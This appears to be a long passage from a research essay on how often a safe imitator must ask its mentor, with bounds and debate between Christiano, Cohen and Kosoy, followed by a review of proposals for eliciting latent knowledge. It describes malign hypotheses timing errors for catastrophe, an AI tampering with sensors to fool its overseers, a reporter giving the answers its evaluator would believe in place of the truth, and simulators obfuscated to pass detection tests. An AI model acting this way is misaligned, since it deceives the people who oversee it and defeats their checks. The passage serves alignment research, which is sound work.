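An agent that asks its mentor about everything makes no mistakes of its own, but it saves her no work. How often an agent must ask depends on the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, and therefore on the length of the shortest program for that policy. In the worst case, each extra bit doubles the number of queries, and neither kind of description of a whole person is short enough to keep that number practical. Under better conditions, each bit of total length adds at most about one query, and the doubling applies only to the bits by which the true model is longer than the malign models competing with it.

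### How the imitator decides when to ask

Before each action, the imitator of Cohen and colleagues ranks the policies by the weight they have after all the mentor's answers so far. It keeps a policy if

weight of the policy ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all policies ranked above it),

where α is a threshold that the designers choose in advance. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second policy passes because 0.3 is a third of 0.9. The third has only a tenth of the total, so the imitator ignores it. Every policy ranked above another weighs at least as much, so the imitator can never keep more than 1/α policies, or five in this case.

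Suppose the mentor presses one of two buttons. The first policy gives the left button a probability of 0.9 and the right button 0.1. The second gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator takes the lower number for each button, so it presses left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.1. It asks with the remaining probability of 0.2.

If the first policy is the mentor's, the imitator presses the right button on its own exactly as often as she would. She also sometimes presses it when the imitator asks her, which adds 0.2 × 0.1 and brings the total probability to 0.12, or 1.2 times her own. In general, a query probability of θ can make an action up to 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if she always acted herself, and these factors multiply over many steps.

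The policies in the paper predict the mentor but not the rest of the world. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that the imitator can therefore be bigger than what it models. Under his argument about the computer's walls, the prior can also contain a model of the whole world, but that argument doesn't cover the number of queries. If the agent had to predict the world too, a bound of this kind would presumably contain the weight of the true world model instead of the weight of the mentor's policy.

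### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, |A| the number of available actions, and θ_t the probability of a query at step t. The theorem on queries is

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all steps, without end. A finite sum of cubes forces the query probability towards zero, but it doesn't limit the number of queries. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6. The agent would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and it would never stop asking altogether.

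Designers can use a second theorem to choose α. The probability that the true policy stays among those the imitator keeps at every step is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% if α is a thousandth of w. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but more policies then have to agree before it acts alone. Designers have to guess w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on how to do this. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound on queries grows in proportion to 1/w⁴. For a policy whose shortest program has L bits, the bound is about a constant times 2^(4L).

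The bound on unlikely events compares the imitator with a mentor who chooses every action herself. Let B be an event within the first t steps, p its probability if the mentor acts throughout, and E the event that her true policy always stays among those the imitator keeps. With the imitator acting,

P(B and E) ≤ t²s / [log(t²s / (27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³,

where s is the right-hand side of the theorem on queries. The result requires that the world and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. As p goes to zero, so does the bound, but very slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of p.

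At the travel agency, the imitator asked much less often than these formulas suggest. With α at 10^(−14), it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. A client wanted a restaurant on about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the steps where there was something to decide. Clients were set to quit once it became clear that the recommendations didn't follow their tastes, and none did.

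For the same example, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2×10^50. The bound on the probability of an unlikely event is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the mentor herself would cause the event with a probability of less than about e^(−6×10^19). Cohen and colleagues reached these bounds by a roundabout proof and don't know whether tighter ones are possible.

Christiano asked in the comments for a more useful guarantee, in which a catastrophe would be at most, say, 1.01 times as likely as if the mentor were acting. He expected the number of queries to grow at least in inverse proportion to the margin (0.01 in this example), so a margin ten times smaller would take at least ten times as many queries. Cohen thought the algorithm could achieve this but hadn't proved it. He was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof and not in the algorithm.

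### An example that forces N queries

Another example from Christiano shows that a better proof can't remove the dependence on 1/w without further assumptions. There are N equally likely hypotheses about a mentor who never acts at random, and one of them is true. The agent has to make N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest.

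With N = 1,000, one hypothesis always disagrees with the other 999 on the first decision. The hypothesis that disagrees is usually wrong, but on one catastrophic decision it is right and all the others are wrong. The agent can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask every time until it gets there. Each answer before then eliminates one hypothesis. The answer on the catastrophic decision eliminates all the false ones that remain, so the agent can act alone afterward. It therefore asks 1,000 times if that decision comes last, and about 500 times on average if it is equally likely to come at any point.

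Cohen noted that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because some hypotheses drop out, but he accepted the conclusion. The number of queries grows with 1/w in this example, and the bound he had proved was worse than that.

An agent that can tolerate mistakes needs far fewer answers. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes a method that always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Each error eliminates at least half of them, so with a million hypotheses the method makes at most about 20 errors. Trying the hypotheses one at a time could produce 999,999 errors. But following the majority fails in Christiano's example, where the majority is wrong on the decision that matters.

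In learning theory, allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of times it needs to abstain. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports that a learner can avoid all mistakes on N hypotheses if it may abstain up to N − 1 times. If it may also make k mistakes, (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are enough. For a million hypotheses, these limits are 999,999 abstentions with no mistakes allowed, 2,000 with one and 300 with two.

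The high number for a learner that must never err reflects a real need for examples, not just a cautious proof. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a rule that labels exactly one of 2^n possible inputs "yes". A learner that guesses "no" until it has seen that input makes at most one mistake, but one that has to be certain may need 2^n − 1 examples, which is over a million for n = 20.

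### Asking only when malign hypotheses could change the answer

In the same comments, Kosoy suggested a compromise in which the agent follows the majority when its lead is too large for malign hypotheses to have produced, and asks otherwise. Her sketch assumes two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. It also assumes that the designers know an upper bound ε on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses and a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the true one. At the start, the agent discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ.

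At each step, the agent adds up the weight of the remaining hypotheses that support each action. It takes an action if that action leads by more than ε or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other, and otherwise it asks. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the weights are 0.40 for pressing the left button and 0.05 for pressing the right. Even if malign hypotheses made up 0.01 of the weight for left, the others would still favour it by 0.39 to 0.05, so the agent presses left. If the weights have shrunk to 0.004 and 0.003, malign hypotheses could account for the whole difference, so the agent asks.

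The queries fall into two phases. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, the agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. This can happen about log2(1/ε) times. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more queries. The total is roughly

queries ≈ log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

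Christiano agreed that this settled the question for mentors who never act at random. For others, he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², because a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. Cohen was also a little wary of extending the argument to mentors who act at random, because probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible for a sequence of zeros and ones.

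The sketch assumes that any agent without malign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy described a problem with a similar assumption. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that every dangerous strategy takes many extra bits to describe, even given a description of the mentor.

Christiano raised two practical problems. Efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and an agent that has to compare all the serious ones might need ε/δ times as much computation. Stopping to wait for an answer may also be unsafe if many trustworthy AI systems do so at the same time.

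### Putting the two lengths into the formulas

Let L be the length of the true model, and suppose that the malign hypotheses together weigh as much as one program g bits shorter. Then δ is 2^(−L), ε is 2^(−(L−g)), and Kosoy's estimate becomes

queries ≈ (L − g) + 2^g.

If the true model is 10 bits longer than its rivals, the second term is 1,024. If it is 100 bits longer, the term is about 1.3×10^30, and a mentor answering one query per second would need 4×10^22 years. When the mentor's choices involve chance, Christiano squares the term, which gives about a million in the first case and 1.6×10^60 in the second.

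A single malign program wouldn't cause this many queries. Cohen pointed out that one answer exposes it, even if it has n times the weight of the true program. Christiano replied that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding up to 100 bits to it gives about 2^100 malign programs no longer than the true one. If the extra bits do nothing, all these programs make the same error at the same time, and one answer still exposes them all. But the extra bits could instead encode the step on which each program makes its error, and then each program might need its own query.

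The table uses the 19-bit restaurant policy and two description lengths for a whole person. The direct description is 3.6×10^10 bits long. The located one is half as long, assuming the laws of physics supply the other half.

| Shortest description of the mentor | First phase | Second phase, 10-bit gap | Second phase, 100-bit gap | Christiano's N-query example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant form, 19 bits | 9 | 1,024 | Impossible | About 500,000 |
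| Located, 1.8×10^10 bits | 1.8×10^10 | 1,024 | 1.3×10^30 | 2^(1.8×10^10) |
| Direct, 3.6×10^10 bits | 3.6×10^10 | 1,024 | 1.3×10^30 | 2^(3.6×10^10) |

In the N-query example, the number of queries depends only on the total length of the description. A century has about 2^31.6 seconds, so at one query per second, the mentor's policy would have to fit into 31 bits for the queries to finish within a century. The restaurant policy would take six days. Using a located description for a whole person removes billions of bits from the exponent, but the number of queries is still impossibly large.

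In Kosoy's estimate, the total length determines only the first phase. At one query per second, that phase takes about 570 years with the located description and 1,140 with the direct one. These are upper limits because the agent asks only when the two sides are close. Recordings of the mentor's past decisions can replace many queries, and one choice among 100 keys can provide several bits.

The second phase depends only on g, so it matters which kind of description the malign rivals use. If a rival and the honest model are both located descriptions, their history bits cancel, leaving only the difference between their laws, bridge rules and addresses. That difference may be a few hundred bits in either direction.

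The bits don't cancel if the honest model is direct and the rival is located. With the lengths in the table, the honest model would be about 1.8×10^10 bits longer than the rival, and the second phase would take 2^(1.8×10^10) queries. A universal prior avoids this if it contains an honest located description that matches the mentor's answers, because the mentor's policy then gets the weight of the shorter program. A strict memory limit avoids it by excluding both honest and malign worlds. The worst choice would be a prior that somehow admits the malign worlds but not the honest one.

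If the direct description is the shortest, the rivals are probably less of a problem. They would need about as many bits to describe the mentor, plus more to describe a world with agents in it. Then ε would be smaller than δ, and the second phase would disappear.

### Do most wrong models fail early?

Cohen thought Christiano's N-query example was preposterous as a description of the real world, because in it each answer usually eliminates only one hypothesis. He wrote that if an agent's first observation were a paragraph of his comment, at least half of the models given more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as each answer eliminates a constant fraction of these models, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/w, and so in proportion to the length in bits.

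Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument for letting the mentor choose every action at first and treating the resulting weights as a new prior. If models holding half the weight confidently predict the wrong action each time, the true policy's weight nearly doubles with every answer. The restaurant policy would need about 19 such answers. But if only one wrong model fails at each step, the true policy's weight hardly changes.

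Cohen wasn't convinced that the phase of rapid elimination ever ends. If it does, he argued, all the remaining leading models can predict the mentor, and the false ones err deliberately. The relevant quantity would then be the ratio of malign weight to true weight, which he thought was nothing like the 2^(10^14) Christiano had started with. A number of queries proportional to that ratio didn't seem very bad to him.

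Christiano answered that the phase must end if there are any malign models, since a competent one would err less than once in any feasible period of training. He accepted that the logarithmic relationship would hold for a while, but said that a theorem should cover this if safety relies on it. Cohen agreed, though he suspected that formalizing the step might amount to writing his English argument in mathematics and calling it an assumption. If the gap were 100 bits, which he considered possible, a number of queries that grew linearly with the ratio would be unworkable.

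They also disagreed about whether malign models would spread out their errors. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same moments, because some moments are much better for an attack than others, so one answer from the mentor would expose them all. Spreading out the errors would exhaust the mentor's patience, but a model that errs early and gets caught would not benefit from the mentor's exhaustion.

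Christiano supposed that the agent can make a billion queries and faces a billion competent malign models. He argued that if none of them makes a mistake, they should do at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen replied that the agent asks whenever one of the models it keeps disagrees, rather than rationing its queries in advance, so each attempt to do damage leads to a query instead.

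Cohen's reply is correct if α is low enough and the mentor keeps answering, but it doesn't limit the number of queries. That number depends on what malign models would do, and the only evidence on either side is reasoning about their incentives.

### Bounds from 2024 to 2026

Newer work has found bounds that don't grow exponentially with the length of the mentor's policy, but they rely on different assumptions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the covering number, which is roughly the number of candidates needed to approximate every member of the learner's class. For a class of 2^L candidates, that logarithm is at most about L. The bound allows a small average error, which could still include a disastrous mistake. Making the average error ten times smaller takes about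 100 times as many queries.

Choosing when to ask doesn't help much by this kind of measure. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, in general, active querying improves on simply copying recorded demonstrations by at most a logarithmic factor. The main reason to let an agent choose its queries is therefore to prevent rare disasters, and Cohen and colleagues use queries for this purpose.

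Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that an agent cannot, in general, prevent catastrophes unless it keeps asking. Their proof resembles the N-query example in that it divides the possible situations into many sections, and the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer in one. If the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, it never gets an answer in most sections and has to guess there. In the worst case, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

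They then showed that an agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor if the mentor's policy comes from a class that ordinary online learning can handle. The agent also needs a way to measure how similar two situations are, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Over T steps, with each situation described by n numbers, the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

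*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and proved that the agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps take about 32,000 queries if n is 1, compared with 100,000 under the earlier bound. If n is 10, they take about 530,000, which means asking on more than half the steps.

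The agent in this work has no simplicity prior. It takes an action on its own only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a very similar situation. A malign policy could do harm only in a situation that the agent mistakes for a familiar one, so the risk depends on the measure of similarity instead of the prior. For example, two emails that differ by a single "not" may look nearly identical but need opposite answers.

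The length of the mentor's policy still affects these bounds through a factor d, which measures how hard the class of possible policies is to learn. For a finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies, so for all programs of up to L bits it is at most about L. A large d can make the bound uninformative for a very long time. If d were 3.6×10^10 and n were 1, the bound on queries would drop below the number of steps only after about 10^42 steps.

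Cohen et al. later used the 2021 imitator as a base policy for reinforcement learning. If α is small enough, staying close to this imitator restrains the trained AI at least as strongly as staying close to the mentor's true policy would. They say a significant drawback is that the AI may continue to need human oversight. There may also be no policy that stays close to the imitator, because the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one whenever it might ask.

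Except for the impossibility result, these guarantees assume that the mentor's policy, or a good enough approximation, is in the class the agent considers. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that can ask an expert how good each action is. It shows that a few queries can greatly reduce the other experience the learner needs if the expert's policy is in the class, but that access to the expert doesn't improve the guarantees at all if it isn't. A prior that excludes located descriptions to save memory therefore has to contain a direct description that is accurate enough, or asking the mentor more often may not help.

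## How does the same choice arise when an AI is trained to report what it knows?

Developers could train an AI to report what it knows by giving it questions that a person has already answered. But an AI that predicts the person's answers does just as well in this training as one that answers from its own knowledge. To predict those answers, the AI needs a description of the person, which it can either store directly or get by locating the person in a model of the world.

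### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about a vault. An AI protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but most of the AI's possible plans are too complicated for her to follow. The AI therefore relies on a predictor, a model that uses the footage so far to forecast what the camera would show after a given sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to human judges.

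Some plans look good because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they swap it for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for this tampering to forecast the footage correctly, even though the footage doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

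People can supply reliable answers only in simple cases, and two very different reporters fit those answers. One, a direct translator, answers from what the predictor represents as true. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while the diamond's owner describes its location as the vault, a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of the owner's descriptions they match.

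A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a human would believe after seeing them. Its answers match the translator's as long as the human is right. When a plan fools the human into believing the diamond is safe, the simulator answers that it is safe.

If some of the human's answers are wrong, training favours the simulator, which can reproduce her mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see several ways to reduce or tolerate errors. For instance, if 10,000 answers are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 may do no harm. They worry more about the case where the answers contain no errors. Both reporters then fit the answers perfectly, and the result depends on which kind of program the training method is more likely to produce, as it depends on the prior in Bayesian learning.

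### A copy of the human or a pointer to one

The evaluator, whose answers train the reporter, plays the same role here as the mentor did for an imitator. A reporter that simulates her can contain its own model of her, which is a direct description. If the predictor has a model of people, the reporter can use that instead. It then needs only instructions for finding that model, giving it the footage and the question, and reading off the answer. These instructions describe her by locating her in a learned model of the world.

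Such a pointer should take far fewer bits than the located description of a mentor did. Training has already produced the predictor, so the reporter only has to encode the bridge rule, not the laws of physics or the history bits. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, an address for one of them takes 43 bits. The code to read off an answer might take tens of thousands more, as it did for keystrokes. A copy of a whole person could take up to 3.6×10^10 bits, although a model that only answers questions about a vault should take far fewer.

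Christiano and colleagues don't count bits this way. In their main argument, the simulator has its own model of the human, and they discuss pointing only in an appendix. Earlier in 2021, pointing had been Christiano's main example of the problem. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he noted that an AI that already has to predict humans can reuse that machinery to score well in training. To answer honestly, it may need new machinery for putting its thoughts into words.

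Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for concentrating on the copy. First, preventing the reporter from using the predictor's model of humans isn't enough, because the reporter could still build its own, and even that might be simpler than a translator. Second, the copy requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't matter whether the predictor has a model of humans. They think the copy and the pointer behave similarly in most other respects. That seems right for some of the penalties they consider, but not all.

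The vault also shows why pointing to the human in a model may not be easy. The camera films the diamond and perhaps some robbers, but not the evaluator watching the footage. The predictor may therefore have a good model of how thieves move and almost no model of what a viewer would conclude. Even if the predictor had a full model of her, the reporter would have to set up a scene that the predictor isn't forecasting, in which she watches this video and hears this question. An imitator has the same difficulty with questions that nobody asked its mentor. Experiments on trained networks can test how much of a human model they contain and whether they can find it.

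Locating a human in the predictor's model is easier if someone regularly visits the vault and writes a report that the predictor has to forecast, because the predictor then already calculates her verdict. Christiano and colleagues mention such a visitor as one kind of sensor, and worry that the AI might incapacitate her and write the report itself.

### Harder training questions

Developers might be able to tell the two reporters apart by collecting answers to harder questions. One person could operate the vault, try to fool everyone else, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives a wrong answer.

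But a reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses would answer correctly and still be simulating human reasoning. It would fail later, when the AI uses a weakness that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but the reporter could then simulate people with assistants. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a predictor can be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than improving human understanding, so people might never catch up with the predictor.

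In an online discussion of their work, a reader objected that better assistants would make the assisted human longer to describe, so the complexity of simulating her wouldn't be fixed. The respondent partly agreed, but suggested that the best human understanding may have an upper limit on its complexity. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case a pointer could locate them there too. If they are separate, a pointer to the predictor's model of people locates only unassisted people, and the reporter has to describe the assistants itself.

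### Penalizing length

Since better data may not be enough, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator even when both reporters fit the data. They first consider penalizing complexity. A translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. A simulator with its own copy also has to specify how the concepts relate to one another, so it should be longer.

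But the copy's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the owner thinks in terms of solid objects and the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to relate the fields to the objects by way of atoms and molecules. If the predictor is complicated enough, the translator becomes the longer program, even if it only has to answer one kind of question.

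The worked example uses the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain these numbers by imagining objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each object, while the simulator needs only a description of how the object behaves. If an object were a random pattern of a million cells, specifying the pattern would take a million bits, but describing the object's speed, direction and how often it appears might take only a few hundred.

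Real patterns usually have some order, and a translator can use pointers too. In the one-dimensional automaton, the shortest way to specify the 400-cell pattern was to say where it appeared. Christiano and colleagues propose something similar for diamonds. The reporter could search the predictor for something rare, hard and sparkly that occurs in the Earth's mantle. This description could be much shorter than a full definition based on the arrangement of quarks. But the search might return whatever makes people believe there is a diamond, so the instructions would have to rule that out.

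Pointing to the human makes the length penalty less useful. Suppose the copy takes a million bits, the translator 200,000 and the pointer 50,000. The penalty would favour the translator over the copy, but the pointer over both. If the copy were the only alternative to the translator, developers could hope that the penalty works while predictors are still small. With a predictor that models people well, the penalty could fail much earlier.

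### Penalizing computation time

Penalizing slow reporters might favor a translator over a simulator, because a simulator has to run through a human's reasoning for every question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But looking up an answer also takes time if the answer depends on a large share of 10^13 variables, and for a large enough predictor, simulating a human might be faster.

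The translator has an advantage here that could grow along with the predictor. A simulator that always does its best reasoning spends more time on harder problems, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. Someone in the same online discussion asked why this reuse wouldn't also help with length. The reply was that it does, but that it can't save more bits than the human's model contains. There is no such limit on the time it saves.

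To benefit from this, developers would need training questions whose answers are hard to work out from the footage but easy to look up in the predictor. Questions about an encrypted message wouldn't help, because the predictor can't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to build such a dataset, but they can't rule out that it's possible, and they consider this idea more hopeful than the earlier ones.

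Pointing to the predictor's model of the evaluator saves little time if the reporter has to run that model itself, because this takes about as long as running a separate copy of the evaluator. But if the predictor already forecasts a visitor's written report, the reporter can read her verdict in almost no time, and pointing could be the fastest of the three options. Sending someone to check on the diamond would therefore make a penalty on computation time less reliable, even though it gives the owner another source of information.

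### Penalizing the use of late results

The forecast footage is the last thing the predictor computes. A simulator needs the footage, but a translator can use earlier results, such as where the diamond is. The next penalty therefore increases with the total computation used to produce the values the reporter reads. It must also count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work itself.

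Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and an hour later the picture tears. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but a simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage, because the tear would change what the evaluator believes.

In other cases, the evaluator's belief is easier to predict than the truth. Christiano and colleagues imagine a careful robber who first makes the camera show the diamond forever and then steals it only if nobody will notice. After the first step, the evaluator will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering as soon as it can predict either that the diamond will be safe or that the evaluator will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, training can select it.

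A pointer to her finished verdict would do badly under this penalty, because the predictor computes what she writes after it computes what she sees. The reporter could avoid this problem by reusing the predictor's model of her and running it early on partial information, which would let it take the same shortcut as a copy. Whether it would be penalized less than a copy depends on whether the penalty applies to reusing the predictor's model as well as to reading its results.

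### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor, and most changes to that predictor's internal workings would turn the translator's answers into nonsense. A simulator with its own copy reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

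A simulator can get around this penalty by memorizing what the right predictor looks like. Before each answer, it checks one randomly chosen part of the predictor and gives a nonsense answer if that part is wrong. This takes hardly any extra time, and it then works with only one predictor. The penalty still helps if the predictor takes many bits to memorize. But a predictor based on low-level physics could be enormous and still have a short description, because the same few laws apply to every atom.

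Such a predictor also needs a description of how the atoms are arranged at the start, when some of them already make up people. All its information about human psychology has to be in those starting conditions, so its description can't be very short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work. A simulator describes the human part of the predictor as well as a translator does, so the translator would have to gain its advantage by describing the rest better. They also point out that the predictor might start from simpler conditions and let humans evolve, which would make its model of people a located description in the original sense. They don't consider the question completely settled.

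Pointing and copying clearly differ under this penalty. A pointer works only with predictors that keep a usable model of the human in the expected place, so it is already specific to one or a few predictors without memorizing anything. A predictor too complicated to memorize would still prevent the copy from working, but might not prevent the pointer from working.

### Penalizing inconsistent answers

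The last penalty compares answers across many situations. Suppose a pattern of memory access is the first step in corrupting the camera. When this pattern occurs, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49%. The evaluator can see the pattern but doesn't know what it means, so she gives tampering a probability of 1%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of actually stopping the robber.

The diamond then looks safe in about half the forecasts. The evaluator considers tampering and a real rescue equally likely explanations, so a simulator reports each in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, although they would coincide in about 6% of cases if they were independent. A translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a rescue in 1%, with no unusual correlation between the two. Developers could penalize reporters whose answers are unusually correlated.

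A dishonest reporter could look for these links and adjust its answers to hide them. To do so, it has to identify where the evaluator's expectations are wrong, which may not require the full predictor. If the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the evaluator's model, a model twice the size of hers might find many of her errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Locating the human in a world model doesn't help the simulator pass this test, because that human would explain each video separately, just as a copy of the evaluator would.

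### Paying for the human model once

Christiano had earlier proposed a scheme aimed at the pointer itself. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he suggested that the bits needed to specify honest answers could be offset by using them to restrict which models of humans are possible. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger (2021) worked through a precise version of the scheme that he had studied with Christiano.

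In Hubinger's version, an AI has a model of the world and deduces conclusions from it. One set of instructions, the honest head, translates a question into a logical statement, looks for the answer among the conclusions and puts it into words. Another, the mimicry head, treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a conclusion about what a human would reply. The mimicry head can be very short because it is a pointer to that conclusion, while the honest head needs a lot of information about language to interpret the question.

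The AI's model of humans might already contain information about how people connect words with facts. Hubinger finds it plausible that the honest head could reuse this information, which would make the two heads about equally long. But if the model represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meaning of a word from it. If the model represents those connections directly, it may also include people's mistakes, and the honest head would repeat them if it copied that part.

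The scheme chooses the AI's parameters in two steps. The first set of parameters contains both heads and a model of the world with the human missing. The second set supplies the model of the human, and the prior over this set includes only models that make the two heads agree on the training questions. A model can do this only if it gets the meaning of words right. The honest head already specifies that meaning, so the prior doesn't penalize the information again.

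Let W be the length of the world model without humans, H the length of the human model, F that of the honest head and f that of the mimicry head. Let S be the length of the shortest human model that makes the heads agree. Restricting the choice to models that pass multiplies the weight of each of them by about 2^S, so the correct human model costs only H − S bits, and

honest length = W + F + f + (H − S), mimicking length = W + H + f.

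The two are equal if S equals F. With invented lengths of W = 1,000, H = 500, F = 300 and f = 10, the totals are as follows:

| Prior | Honest AI | Mimicking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simplicity prior | 1,800 bits | 1,510 bits |
| Two steps, agreement saves 300 bits | 1,510 bits | 1,510 bits |
| Two steps, agreement saves 200 bits | 1,610 bits | 1,510 bits |
| Two steps, agreement saves nothing | 1,810 bits | 1,510 bits |

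Even when it works perfectly, the scheme produces only a tie, so developers would need something else to favour the honest AI. A shortfall of even 100 bits would leave the honest AI with almost no weight.

Hubinger describes several ways the savings could fall short. The calculation ignores the bits needed to specify which parameters belong to which step, and he has no satisfactory solution to that problem. The dishonest AI can also exploit the second step, for instance by leaving its whole world model to that step and requiring the model to be logically consistent, which might save many bits. An honest AI could require both consistency and agreement between its heads. But if consistency already determines much of what the model contains about language, requiring agreement saves fewer additional bits, and these no longer offset the bits needed to specify the honest head.

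A dishonest AI could also require its world model to predict one part of each training example from another. This might determine nearly everything in the model, including its knowledge of language, and leave almost nothing for agreement between the heads to determine. To prevent this, Hubinger considers checking whether the two heads agree on all possible inputs instead of only on the training data. Because humans don't know everything, the heads can't always agree, so the scheme must allow disagreement on questions that the human wouldn't understand.

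That exception causes another problem. A human model could save bits by ruling out some complicated event. For example, if it describes people who never choose to live for a million years, it doesn't need to describe how they would behave if they did.

More seriously, a model of a human who understands nothing satisfies the rule without containing any information about language. S then falls to almost nothing, as in the last row of the table, even though such a model couldn't fit the training data. Hubinger calls this problem basically fatal to the version that checks all inputs. Excusing only questions that a human *should* understand might help, but defining those questions takes extra bits, and he had no satisfactory way to do that either.

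### Disguised simulators

The Alignment Research Center, which had published the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), offered prizes for new ideas in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of the proposals into families and lists counterexamples or other objections to them.

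One family of proposals tries to recognize the human simulator by its internal calculations. A simulator has to do much of the reasoning that a human would do, so another model should be able to use those calculations to predict human behaviour. Developers could penalize a reporter if its calculations help another model make such predictions, or if a small change turns the reporter into a good predictor of humans.

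The objection is that a simulator can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it gives the same answers but nobody can use its parts for anything else. Cryptographers widely consider a very strong form of obfuscation possible, and weaker forms would be enough to defeat the proposals. If the simulator is a million bits shorter than the translator, obfuscation can add nearly a million bits and the simulator will still be shorter. Undoing the obfuscation may be harder than learning to predict humans from scratch, so the test can't be used to tell an obfuscated simulator from an honest translator.

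To improve the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, two proposals would also penalize any reporter that developers could easily change into one that does. The same objection applies, since obfuscation can make that change difficult. A pointer might pass some of these tests even without obfuscation, because most of the human-like reasoning takes place in the predictor.

Other proposals would penalize a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's values. A translator may need many values to work out where the diamond is, while a pointer to a visitor's written verdict may need only a few, so the penalty could favour the pointer. If the reporter can choose which values to read, the careful robber is a problem again, because fewer values may be enough to work out what the evaluator will believe.

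Some entrants suggested training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. For the first predictor, translation might be the shortest method, and each later reporter would need only a small change. But a predictor can develop a new way of forecasting that at first has little influence on its predictions. The translator then has to learn to translate the whole new method at once, while a dishonest reporter can simply add a human simulator for the new part.

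Another proposal gives the predictor a reason to be honest by letting it ask a second AI, which reasons in human terms, to do part of its work. The second AI can help if the predictor describes the situation accurately. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor could instead describe a made-up room with a computer in the corner. If the computer's output seems important for what happens next, the second AI will work out what the computer is computing, which can be any calculation the predictor chooses.

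### What came after the penalties

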